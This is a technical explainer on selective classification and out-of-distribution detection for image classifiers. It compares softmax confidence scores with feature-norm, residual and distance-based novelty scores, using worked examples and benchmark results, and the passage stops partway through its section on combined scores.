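# Combining softmax confidence with feature-based novelty signals to decide when a classifier should abstain

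## What should a classifier refuse to answer, and how is a rejection score judged?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. In selective classification, the program may also abstain, which means it returns no label and the picture goes to a person or a slower procedure. This option matters most where a wrong label could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

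A classifier should reject images from a known class that it would mislabel, and images that belong to none of its classes, for which any label would be wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a grizzly bear and assigns it to one of its training classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mention fire detectors, which must detect real smoke without raising the alarm over fog or steam. Most researchers have studied the two kinds of failure separately and built different methods for each, although a deployed classifier encounters both.

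### From an image to a rejection score

Suppose a network has learned to tell cats, dogs and rabbits apart, and someone gives it a photograph of a cat. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the last hidden layer outputs a vector z whose entries are the features. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, z has 2,048 entries. The final layer then computes one number per class, v = Wz + b, with weights W and offsets b that come out of training. These class scores are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

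p_i = exp(v_i) / (exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_K)), for K classes.

If the logits for cat, dog and rabbit are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The network predicts "cat", and its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 84.4%.

Softmax entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, uses all the class probabilities, not just the largest. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The cat photograph has an entropy of 0.52 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. High entropy means low confidence, so researchers use −H as the confidence score.

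A rejection score S(x) is any number that should be high for trustworthy predictions and low for the rest. The operator sets a threshold t, and the classifier accepts its prediction if S(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. With MSP as the score and t = 0.8, the classifier accepts the prediction "cat". At t = 0.9 it abstains, even though "cat" was right. Raising the threshold rejects more errors but also more correct predictions.

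In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for two related but separate problems, detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They warned against reading MSP as the probability that a prediction is correct. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, misclassified images still had an average MSP of 80%. They attributed these high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small increases in a logit into large changes in probability.

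The ranking was much better than the raw values. In their CIFAR-10 test, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. A rejection rule needs only the ranking, because the threshold can be set at any value. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the same paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and five years later MSP was still a baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

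### Correct, misclassified and novel inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and the network either predicts its class correctly or misclassifies it. A novel input, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), belongs to none of the classes. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives the example of a car shown to a classifier of pets. A crayon drawing of a cat is unusual but not novel by this definition, because it still has a correct class. The car has no correct class, and the softmax has no "none of these" option, so its probabilities must still sum to one over the pet classes.

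Novel inputs vary in how closely they resemble the known classes. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) gives the example of a network that separates tigers from lions, for which a leopard is a near novel input and a car is a far one. Whether an input is novel at all depends on the classifier's task. A network that names dog breeds should reject an unfamiliar breed, but one that only separates dogs from cats does not need to.

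Three detection tasks sort these inputs differently:

| Input | Misclassification detection | Novelty detection | Joint rejection task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accept | accept | accept |
| Misclassified | reject | accept | reject |
| Novel | absent from the test | reject | reject |

Novelty detection and the joint task treat misclassified inputs differently. A novelty detector can improve by giving a misclassified cat the same high score as a correctly classified one, because both are in-distribution and should be accepted. That change hurts someone who wants reliable labels. Improving novelty detection can therefore make a score worse for rejection, and Kim and colleagues found several novelty detectors that did worse than plain MSP on the joint task.

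Kim and colleagues posed the joint task in 2021 under the name "unknown detection". They argued that a system that solves it can ask a user to step in whenever the score falls below a preset threshold. In 2022, Xia and Bouganis renamed the task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD), to stress that the system's purpose is to assign labels. They also noted that the task doesn't require separating doubt about ambiguous classes from doubt about unfamiliar inputs, as uncertainty researchers often try to do, because both lead to rejection. That holds as long as all rejected inputs go to the same place.

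The two kinds of failure need not be equally common or equally serious. Xia and Bouganis describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The share of in-distribution inputs in the stream is α, so novel inputs make up 1 − α. An accepted misclassification carries a penalty of β, an accepted novel input a penalty of 1 − β, and an accepted correct prediction no penalty. The selective risk is the average penalty over everything the classifier accepts. An operator can choose β but usually has little idea of α before deployment, and the best rejection score may depend on α.

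### AUROC, FPR@95 and AURC

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For the joint task, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen input that should be rejected. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Xia and Bouganis compute it twice, once for correct against misclassified inputs and once for correct against novel ones. The AUROC for any mix of misclassified and novel inputs is a weighted average of these two values, so reporting them separately loses no information and shows whether a method helps or hurts on each kind of input.

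AUROC covers all thresholds, whereas a deployed system has one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of inputs the classifier should reject but accepts when the threshold is set to keep 95% of its correct predictions. Lower is better. If a test yields 200 correct predictions, 40 misclassified images and 100 novel ones, the threshold is the 190th highest score among the correct predictions, say 0.45. If 22 of the misclassified images and 30 of the novel ones score 0.45 or more, FPR@95 is 22/40, or 55%, for misclassifications and 30/100, or 30%, for novel inputs. An operator can find this threshold using only labelled in-distribution images.

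Both measures are suitable for comparing scores on the same network but can mislead when used to compare different networks. Kim and colleagues point out that networks make different mistakes, so each network's detector has a different task. In an extreme case, a network that labels only one image correctly has a perfect AUROC if that image gets the highest score.

Kim and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because it reflects both the network's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, and risk here is the error rate among them, with every accepted novel input counted as an error. A lower area is better. For example, suppose five inputs, in order of falling score, are correct, correct, misclassified, correct and novel. Accepting them one at a time gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their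 average, about 0.20, approximates the area.

One weakness of AURC is that a single confident mistake can raise it sharply. If the misclassified input in the example moves from third place to first, the error rates become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average more than doubles to about 0.50. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives such mistakes too much weight. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted, which gives 0.16 before the move and 0.24 after it. They compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five of them. Small differences in AURC are therefore weak grounds for preferring one score to another.

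AURC also depends on how many novel inputs the test contains. On an ImageNet-based benchmark, Kim and colleagues measured an AURC for MSP of 0.042 on in-distribution images alone and 0.586 on the joint task. The benchmark has more than three novel test images for every in-distribution one, so even a perfect ranking would have a high risk at full coverage. Kim and colleagues compute coverage over all inputs, while Li and colleagues compute it over in-distribution inputs only, so their figures are not directly comparable.

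### The ImageNet-200 experiment

Much of the detailed evidence on combined scores comes from one set of networks that Xia and Bouganis trained for their 2024 paper. The in-distribution data is ImageNet-200, for which Kim and colleagues selected 200 of the 1,000 classes in the photograph collection ImageNet. It has about 250,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, which are all convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image). They trained each one five times from different random seeds and averaged the results. ResNet-50 mislabels 19.01% of the test images, MobileNetV2 21.35% and DenseNet-121 17.20%. The networks stay fixed, so any difference between methods comes from the score.

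Ten datasets supply the novel inputs. The authors sorted nine of them by eye into near and far, and call the grouping informal.

| Novel dataset | Contents | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 | near |
| Caltech-45 | everyday objects and animals from 45 other classes | near |
| Openimage-O | varied photographs outside the ImageNet classes | near |
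| iNaturalist | nature photographs outside the ImageNet classes | near |
| Textures | surface patterns | far |
| SpaceNet | satellite images of Rio de Janeiro | far |
| Colonoscopy | video frames of gastrointestinal lesions | far |
| Colorectal | microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue | far |
| Noise | random pixels at varying scale and contrast | far |
| ImageNet-O | images chosen adversarially with a trained ResNet | none |

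Near-ImageNet-200 is especially hard because it separates known from unknown classes that look alike, such as cricket and grasshopper. Several datasets from earlier benchmarks were left out because they contained images of known classes. The remaining datasets are not equally reliable. The Colonoscopy frames come from only about 30 videos, so many of them are nearly identical. Results on Noise vary widely between training runs. For ResNet-50 with MSP, two standard deviations of FPR@95 come to 20 percentage points, compared with 2 on Near-ImageNet-200. An average over the ten datasets weights them equally, regardless of their size or how closely they resemble what a classifier would encounter in use.

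Plain MSP is the baseline a combined score has to beat. On ResNet-50, it reaches an AUROC of 90.41% against misclassified inputs and 91.50% against novel ones, averaged over the ten datasets. The matching FPR@95 values are 52.13% and 41.30%, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions still accepts more than half of the misclassified inputs and about two in five novel images.

These networks were designed between 2016 and 2018. Studies in 2026 tested newer ones. Li and colleagues ran the joint task on DeiT-B and a large DINOv3 model, both transformers, which are networks that relate patches of an image to one another. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) covered the transformers ViT and Swin, the newer convolutional networks ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, and DINOv2, which learns its features without labels. Its test images are corrupted, stylised or otherwise difficult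 but still belong to known classes, so its results apply to misclassified inputs and not to novel ones.

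## What do feature norms, residuals and distances show that softmax confidence misses?

Mapping features to logits loses information, and so does converting logits to softmax probabilities. Two images with very different features can therefore have the same MSP and entropy, in which case no threshold on either score can separate them. Feature norms, residuals and distances use the feature vector itself.

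### Feature changes that leave the softmax unchanged

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(v_i) gives

p_i = 1 / (exp(v_1 − v_i) + … + exp(v_K − v_i)).

The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each difference is a linear function of the features, v_j − v_i = (w_j − w_i)·z + b_j − b_i, where w_i is the row of W for class i. The K − 1 differences between class 1 and the other classes determine all the others. If the feature vector changes in a direction orthogonal to all K − 1 corresponding weight differences, w_j − w_1, every class probability stays the same.

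A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With 200 classes, at most 199 independent directions in feature space can affect its softmax, which leaves at least 1,849 that have no effect. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least 1,049 directions still have no effect.

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with class weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and zero offsets. Its logits are then the first two features.

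| Feature vector | Logits | MSP | Feature norm | Residual along the third axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 8) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 12 | 8 |
| (2.2, 0.2, 0) | 2.2 and 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 0 |

Suppose that (3, 1, 0) is typical of the training data, and that training features hardly vary along the third axis. The vector (3, 1, 8) is then unlike anything in the training set, but only the residual flags it. Its norm is higher than that of (3, 1, 0), and a high norm normally suggests a familiar input. The vector (2.2, 0.2, 0) has no residual, but its norm is unusually low.

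The energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, captures one of the lost directions because it rises when every logit rises. It is 3.13 for (3, 1, 0) and 2.33 for (2.2, 0.2, 0). It is also 3.13 for (3, 1, 8) because the third feature doesn't enter any logit.

A feature direction that has no effect on the softmax may carry no information about novelty. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the features only through the softmax, so it does not directly train the network to separate familiar from novel inputs in such directions. Each feature-based score assumes that novel inputs differ from familiar ones in a particular way, and they may not.

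### Feature norm

The feature norm is the sum of the absolute feature values, ‖z‖₁ = |z_1| + … + |z_L|, for L features. It can signal novelty if novel inputs activate the network less strongly than familiar ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes this difference to training, which forces the network to produce large norms for the images it learns from.

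Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a general push towards larger norms does not fully explain why norms separate familiar images from novel ones. When they trained a network with weight decay, which penalises large weights, its feature norms shrank overall but still clearly separated the two groups.

Their own explanation treats the norm as the confidence of a second classifier hidden inside the network. For the last hidden layer, this classifier uses W with each positive weight replaced by 1 and every other weight by −1. Each class logit is then the sum of some features minus the sum of the others. For the features (3, 0.5, 2), a class with signs (1, −1, 1) gets a logit of 4.5. No pattern of signs can give more than 5.5, which is the feature norm. The norm is therefore an upper limit on the hidden classifier's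 largest logit, and the two are equal when the signs for the predicted class match the signs of the features.

Park and colleagues argue that training aligns these signs. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the norm and the hidden classifier's largest logit shrank as the signs aligned. Earlier theoretical work concluded that classifiers are less confident on novel inputs under certain conditions, and a less confident hidden classifier means a smaller norm. The formal result assumes that the hidden logits are already small enough on the novel input, so it explains why norm and confidence are related but doesn't guarantee that a particular novel image will have a low norm.

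The explanation also implies that the norm should detect novel images regardless of what the classes are. Park and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different labels. Networks trained on random labels still gave training images larger norms than novel ones, but networks trained with a single label for every image did not. The difference carried over to unseen CIFAR-10 images only when the images that shared a label were also related in content, so it did not carry over with random labels.

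Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) describe a similar geometry in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that the features of novel inputs concentrate around one point, and they score each input by its distance from that point. If the point were the origin, their score would be the Euclidean length of the feature vector.

Novel inputs tend to have low feature norms, but there are many exceptions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared norms across a range of ImageNet classifiers and found that natural photographs of unknown classes often had larger norms than ImageNet photographs, while noise and other very simple synthetic images tended to have smaller ones. They point out that the earlier evidence for low norms came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. The norm may therefore be most useful for images that are easy to recognise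 as foreign, and of little help with unfamiliar animals or objects.

Familiar images can have low feature norms too. Training switches some neurons on for a class and others off, and Park and colleagues note that the plain norm measures only the active ones. A familiar image that the network recognises partly by which neurons are inactive can therefore look novel. Their negative-aware norm accounts for both active and inactive neurons.

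Other remedies change which layer the norm is taken from or how the network is trained. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* makes artificial novel images from the training set and picks the block of layers where their norms differ most from those of the originals. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, 2024) scales features to a common length during training but uses the unscaled features for detection. This improved novelty detection without reducing classification accuracy.

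### Residual

The residual measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. *ViM* (2022) introduced it as one part of a combined score. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Move the origin of feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square). The logits are then W(z − o), without a separate offset.
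2. Write the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix F, and compute the eigenvectors of FᵀF. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the training features extend furthest from the new origin.
3. Keep the top D eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix P. They span the principal subspace.

The residual of a new input is r(z) = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(z − o)‖₂, the Euclidean length of the component of z − o that is orthogonal to the principal subspace.

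*In or Out?* (2023) states the assumption that meaningful features lie in a low-dimensional subspace of feature space, and that novel inputs also have a component outside it. The subspace's dimension, D, is set more by convention than by measurement. Xia and Bouganis follow *ViM* and keep 1,000 dimensions when the network has more than 1,500 features, and 512 otherwise. For ResNet-50, that leaves 1,048 dimensions for the residual.

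According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the residual uses information that the projection from features to logits loses. But the directions the residual measures only partly overlap with those the softmax ignores. The spread of the training features determines the principal subspace, and the classifier's weights affect it only through the choice of origin, so some directions outside the subspace may still affect the softmax. The 1,000-dimensional subspace must also share at least 801 dimensions with the 1,849 that the softmax ignores (1,000 + 1,849 − 2,048), and a change within those shared dimensions alters neither the class probabilities nor the residual.

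### Mahalanobis distance and KNN distance

Distances to the training features can register changes in those dimensions as well. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the average feature vector of each class. Let μ_c be the mean of the training features in class c, and let C be the covariance matrix of the training features around their own class means, pooled over all classes. The score is

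d(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This is a squared distance, but squaring does not affect the ranking. The inverse covariance gives deviations more weight in directions where training features vary little. In the three-feature example, suppose a class has mean (3, 1, 0), standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5 along the three axes, and no correlations. The vector (3, 1, 8) then scores (8/0.5)² = 256, whereas (2.2, 0.2, 0) scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

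The formula comes from a model in which each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Novel inputs should then fall far from every class mean, relative to the spread within classes. If some classes are much more spread out than others, the pooled covariance fits none of them well.

The KNN distance doesn't need a model of how the features are distributed. It scales every feature vector to length one, ẑ = z/‖z‖₂, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

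d_k(z) = ‖ẑ − ẑ_(k)‖₂.

KNN detection relies on the assumption that novel inputs point in directions where training features are sparse. Feature vectors are scaled to unit length before distances are measured. If (3, 1, 0) is the nearest training vector and k = 1, the distance is 1.12 for (3, 1, 8) and 0.23 for (2.2, 0.2, 0). The distance for (6, 2, 0) is zero because scaling removes all information about length. A KNN detector has to store training features and search them for every new input. Xia and Bouganis reduce this storage and searching by sampling 12,500 training vectors, with k = 10. Park and colleagues warn that the sample size and k need careful tuning.

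Residuals and distances are larger for inputs that seem novel, so researchers reverse their signs when they need a confidence score.

### How well each score works alone

Xia and Bouganis measured these scores separately on their ImageNet-200 networks and on BiT ResNetV2-101, a larger pre-trained network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. In each cell below, the first number is the AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones, and the second is the average AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from novel ones.

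| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | BiT ResNetV2-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 / 91.5 | 89.6 / 91.9 | 90.3 / 91.9 | 86.4 / 90.1 |
| Feature norm | 48.1 / 79.2 | 53.6 / 82.2 | 36.9 / 63.8 | 47.8 / 69.8 |
| Residual | 47.6 / 58.4 | 42.0 / 40.4 | 46.1 / 70.5 | 50.2 / 87.0 |
| KNN distance | 68.6 / 90.2 | 68.2 / 87.6 | 71.8 / 90.1 | 54.1 / 90.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 50.0 / 61.5 | 44.4 / 42.5 | 57.0 / 73.6 | 56.8 / 90.6 |

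On ResNet-50, the norm, residual and Mahalanobis distance detect misclassified inputs about as well as random guessing. A threshold on the norm that keeps 95% of correct predictions also keeps 94.7% of misclassified ones. This is expected from how the scores are defined, because a cat that the network mistakes for a dog may have ordinary dog-like features, with a typical norm and a short distance to the dog images in the training set. The KNN distance contains some information about errors, perhaps because ambiguous images tend to lie in sparser regions, but it is still more than 20 percentage points behind MSP on ResNet-50.

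None of the four scores beats MSP on novel inputs either when the ResNet-50 results are averaged, but the results vary widely with the kind of image. On Near-ImageNet-200, where the unknown classes resemble the known ones, the KNN distance reaches only 68.3% against 85.6% for MSP. On Textures it reaches 98.1% against 92.9%, and on Noise 99.7% against 89.3%. MSP accepts 36.6% of the Textures images (FPR@95), and the KNN distance only 9.2%. Features can therefore reveal novelty that softmax confidence misses, mostly when the image differs from the training photographs in more than its class.

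The norm has the same bias. On ResNet-50, it detects Noise and the microscope images in Colorectal with AUROCs above 97%, but Near-ImageNet-200 with only 52.3%. On DenseNet-121, the AUROC for Near-ImageNet-200 is 42.1%, so a novel image has a larger norm than a correctly classified one more than half the time. This agrees with what Müller and Hein found for natural photographs.

A score with an AUROC below 50% misleads a rule that treats it as evidence of familiarity. On MobileNetV2, the residual's average AUROC for novel inputs is 40.4%. It falls to 22.9% on iNaturalist, so these nature photographs usually fit the principal subspace better than correctly classified images do. Reversing the score's sign would help on that dataset but hurt on Textures, where the residual is slightly better than guessing. An operator who doesn't know which novel images will arrive can't choose the right sign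 in advance.

The residual and the Mahalanobis distance rise and fall together across the four networks, and their averages for novel inputs never differ by more than four points. This is probably because the inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to directions in which the training data varies little, and the residual consists mainly of those directions.

Both scores do much better on BiT ResNetV2-101. The comparison is partly unfair, because Xia and Bouganis left out Near-ImageNet-200 and Caltech-45, whose classes overlap with the network's 1,000 classes. But this explains little of the improvement, since leaving out those two datasets would raise the residual's average on ResNet-50 only from 58.4% to 61.5%, far below its 87.0% on BiT. A DenseNet-121 with the same 1,000 classes and eight novel datasets reaches 73.4% with the residual and 68.3% with the Mahalanobis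 distance.

Xia and Bouganis suggest that the cause may be that BiT uses weight standardisation and group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. These are different ways of keeping the numbers inside a network on a stable scale. They might also limit how sharply features change when the image changes, which had helped Gaussian-based detectors in earlier work. The explanation is untested and rests on a single network.

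### Normalised and multi-layer Mahalanobis distances

Müller and Hein examined why the Mahalanobis distance varies so much between networks. They set the threshold to keep 95% of all in-distribution inputs, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, so their FPR@95 differs from the one for the joint task. On NINCO, a set of photographs from unknown classes, 58.2% of the novel images passed the threshold with a SwinV2 transformer, but only 31.3% did with a ViT. The SwinV2 model was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

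They traced the difference to the assumption that features within a class are Gaussian. In high dimensions, such features should all have nearly the same norm. The norms of SwinV2's features varied far more, both within and between classes, and some classes' features were more spread out than others'. As a result, feature vectors with a small norm got a small Mahalanobis distance whether or not they were novel.

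Müller and Hein demonstrated the effect by multiplying the features of novel images by a constant and leaving those of familiar images unchanged. When they doubled the novel features, the detector rejected all the novel images. When they shrank the features to about half their original length, it accepted them all. It still did so when the constant was zero, which gave every novel image the same all-zero feature vector. A detector that measures distance from class means should give such a vector a high novelty score. The result also explains why the method often failed on black or single-colour images, which tend to have small feature norms.

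Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its Euclidean length before estimating the class means and covariance, and does the same with each new input. The distance formula is otherwise unchanged. Over 44 ImageNet models and five novel datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for MSP and 48.9% for the KNN distance. Normalisation improved the result on 41 of the models. On 17 simple noise tests, the SwinV2 model failed ten with the ordinary distance and none after normalisation.

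One of the three exceptions is a standard ResNet-50, whose average FPR@95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalisation lowered the rate from 75.5% to 65.4% on near novel images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far ones, evidently because discarding the norm removed some useful information about far novel inputs. The other two exceptions are ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, whose feature norms already varied little. Architecture alone doesn't determine how well the ordinary distance works, since fine-tuning the same kind of pre-trained ViT with different settings changed the distance's FPR@95 from 25.7% to 54.2%.

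*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports a similar benefit using a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a probability density without assuming that it is Gaussian. Scaling the features to equal length before fitting the flow strongly improved detection of far novel inputs. Without scaling, even a perfect picture of a cat could seem novel because its features had an unusually high norm. Norms can therefore cause problems for non-Gaussian models too, although the ResNet-50 result shows that removing them can hurt performance on some networks.

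*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) combines normalisation with features from two layers of a ResNet-18. An early layer supplies 128 values that mainly describe texture, and a late layer supplies 512 that describe content. The method joins and normalises these features, then computes a Mahalanobis distance on them. A small network merges this distance with softmax entropy and the highest cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, the method's average AUROC for novelty detection was 94.8%, compared with 89.7% for the KNN distance.

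Much of that advantage may come from the extra training data. The small network learned from 5,000 real novel images of house numbers, and one of the three novel test sets consisted of other images from the same collection. The KNN detector had no such examples. Ray also tested a training penalty that pulls the features of each class closer to their centre. It improved classification accuracy but lowered the average novelty AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%, so tighter class clusters do not necessarily make novel inputs easier to detect. Neither this experiment nor the comparison of 44 models measured how well the improved distances separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

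## Why do plain sums and products weaken the detection of misclassifications?

Softmax confidence ranks errors well, and feature-based scores find some novel inputs that it misses, so an obvious step is to add or multiply the two. Three early methods, GradNorm (2021), ViM (2022) and NNGuide (2023), in effect do this, and all three did well on novelty benchmarks. Xia and Bouganis tested ViM and GradNorm on the joint task and found both much worse than MSP at detecting misclassified inputs. Adding or multiplying the scores causes part of the loss, and replacing MSP with the energy score, as ViM and NNGuide do, causes another part.

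### The energy score

The energy score uses only the logits, so it isn't a blend, but it shows how a score can improve at novelty detection while getting worse at finding errors. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for MSP. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

E = log(exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_K)), and log MSP = v_max − E,

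where v_max is the largest logit. Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction makes MSP a poor novelty score. Both v_max and E tend to be higher for familiar images, so much of the difference between familiar and novel images cancels out. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a novel image of a house number have almost the same MSP, 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six novel datasets, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of novel images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, at a threshold that kept 95% of all in-distribution images.

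The same equation also shows what the switch costs. Rearranged, it reads E = v_max − log MSP, so if two images have the same top logit, the one with the lower MSP has the higher energy score. The cat, dog and rabbit classifier illustrates this:

| Input | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 4.17 |
| Animal that could be a cat or a dog | 4, 3.9, 1 | 0.51 | 4.67 |
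| Novel object | 2, 0, −1 | 0.84 | 2.17 |

MSP doesn't distinguish the novel object from the clear cat, but it correctly ranks the ambiguous animal last. The energy score ranks the novel object last and the ambiguous animal first, although the network has a nearly even chance of mislabelling that animal.

In practice, the strong second logit explains only a little of the damage. On the ImageNet-200 ResNet-50, Xia and Bouganis measured an AUROC for detecting misclassified inputs of 90.4% with MSP, 83.2% with the largest logit alone and 82.1% with energy. Most of the loss therefore comes from using the absolute level of the logits. Cross-entropy training makes the softmax probabilities approximate the chance of each class given the image, so MSP estimates the chance that the prediction is right. The absolute level of the logits doesn't affect that estimate, so energy varies among familiar images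 partly for reasons that have little to do with correctness.

Novelty detection can improve just because misclassified inputs score more like correct ones, and Xia and Bouganis found that this explained most of energy's advantage over MSP. With iNaturalist as the novel data, energy was better than MSP at separating novel inputs from all in-distribution inputs, but not at separating them from correctly classified ones alone (94.1% AUROC, compared with 94.2% for MSP).

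ResNet-50 classifies about 81% of the test images correctly, so its overall AUROC for novelty detection is 0.81 times the AUROC for correct against novel inputs, plus 0.19 times the AUROC for misclassified against novel inputs. If the first value is 94% and the second is 50%, meaning that misclassified and novel inputs score about the same, the overall AUROC is 85.6%. If a new score raises the second value to 75% and leaves the first unchanged, the overall AUROC rises to 90.4%. That would be a gain of almost five points on a novelty benchmark, but an operator who wants to reject errors would be worse off.

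Other researchers have found the same conflict. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested popular novelty detectors on finding misclassified inputs, and many were useless or harmful. They attribute this to lower confidence on correctly classified inputs, which brings them closer to the misclassified ones. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared 16 detectors on two sets of medical images in which rulers or annotations made some images unfamiliar. Feature-based detectors were usually better than confidence-based ones at spotting these images but worse at predicting errors. An image with a ruler in it may still belong to a known class, so this result supports the general conflict but not the exact figures for novel classes.

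### ViM, GradNorm and NNGuide

*ViM* combines the energy score with the residual r, the length of the feature component outside the main directions of the training data. It adds an imaginary "novel" class to the classifier and gives it the logit αr. The softmax probability of this extra class is the novelty score:

exp(αr) / (exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_K) + exp(αr)).

This probability rises and falls with αr − E, so ranking images by it is the same as ranking them by a weighted difference. Written as a confidence score, the rule is

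ViM = E − αr.

The scale α is the average largest logit divided by the average residual, both measured on training images. If these averages are 12 and 4, α is 3, which makes the extra logit as large on average as the largest real one. Without this scaling, a residual much smaller than the logits would have almost no effect on the softmax.

GradNorm began as a method based on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change a chosen quantity. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, took as that quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between equal class probabilities and the softmax output. Its gradient with respect to logit j is p_j − 1/K. The weight that connects feature z_l to class j affects only that logit, so its gradient is z_l(p_j − 1/K).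 Adding up the absolute values over all weights in the final layer gives a product:

GradNorm = (|z_1| + … + |z_L|) × (|p_1 − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|).

The first factor is the feature norm, and the second measures how far the softmax is from uniform, so neither requires calculating gradients. On BiT ResNetV2-101 with four novel datasets, the average novelty AUROC was 74.7% for the norm alone, 81.7% for the softmax factor alone and 86.3% for the product. Multiplying the two therefore helped with novelty detection, the task Huang and colleagues had set.

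But the softmax factor is a poor substitute for MSP when there are many classes. If a network with 200 classes gives one class a probability of 1, the factor is 1.99. If the network instead splits its probability evenly between two classes, MSP falls from 1 to 0.5, but the factor falls only to 1.98. A 1% increase in the feature norm is enough to cancel this drop. GradNorm therefore barely changes when the network confuses two classes, which is a common reason for a wrong label.

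NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a weight based on nearest neighbours. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as

NNGuide = E(x) × G(x), where G(x) is the average of E(x_i) cos(z_i, z) over k training images.

The cosine measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. The k training images have the largest values of E(x_i) cos(z_i, z), so a neighbour with a higher energy score counts for more. The method searches a random 1% of the training set, with k = 10. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes and five novel datasets, the average share of novel images accepted was 40.0% for energy and 42.7% for the KNN score. A plain product of the two scores lowered this share to 33.5%, a plain sum to 34.0% and NNGuide to 27.8%.

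Park and colleagues expect the weight to lower the score near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low, which could also help detect misclassifications. But energy is not necessarily low near such a boundary, as the ambiguous animal in the table above shows. Xia and Bouganis did not include NNGuide in the ImageNet-200 experiment.

### What a sum trades away

Each image can be plotted as a point, with the primary score on the horizontal axis and the secondary score on the vertical axis. Correct predictions are mostly on the right, and misclassified inputs are further left at about the same height. Novel inputs are also on the left, but lower if the secondary score works. A threshold on the primary score alone is a vertical line, and the classifier accepts everything to its right.

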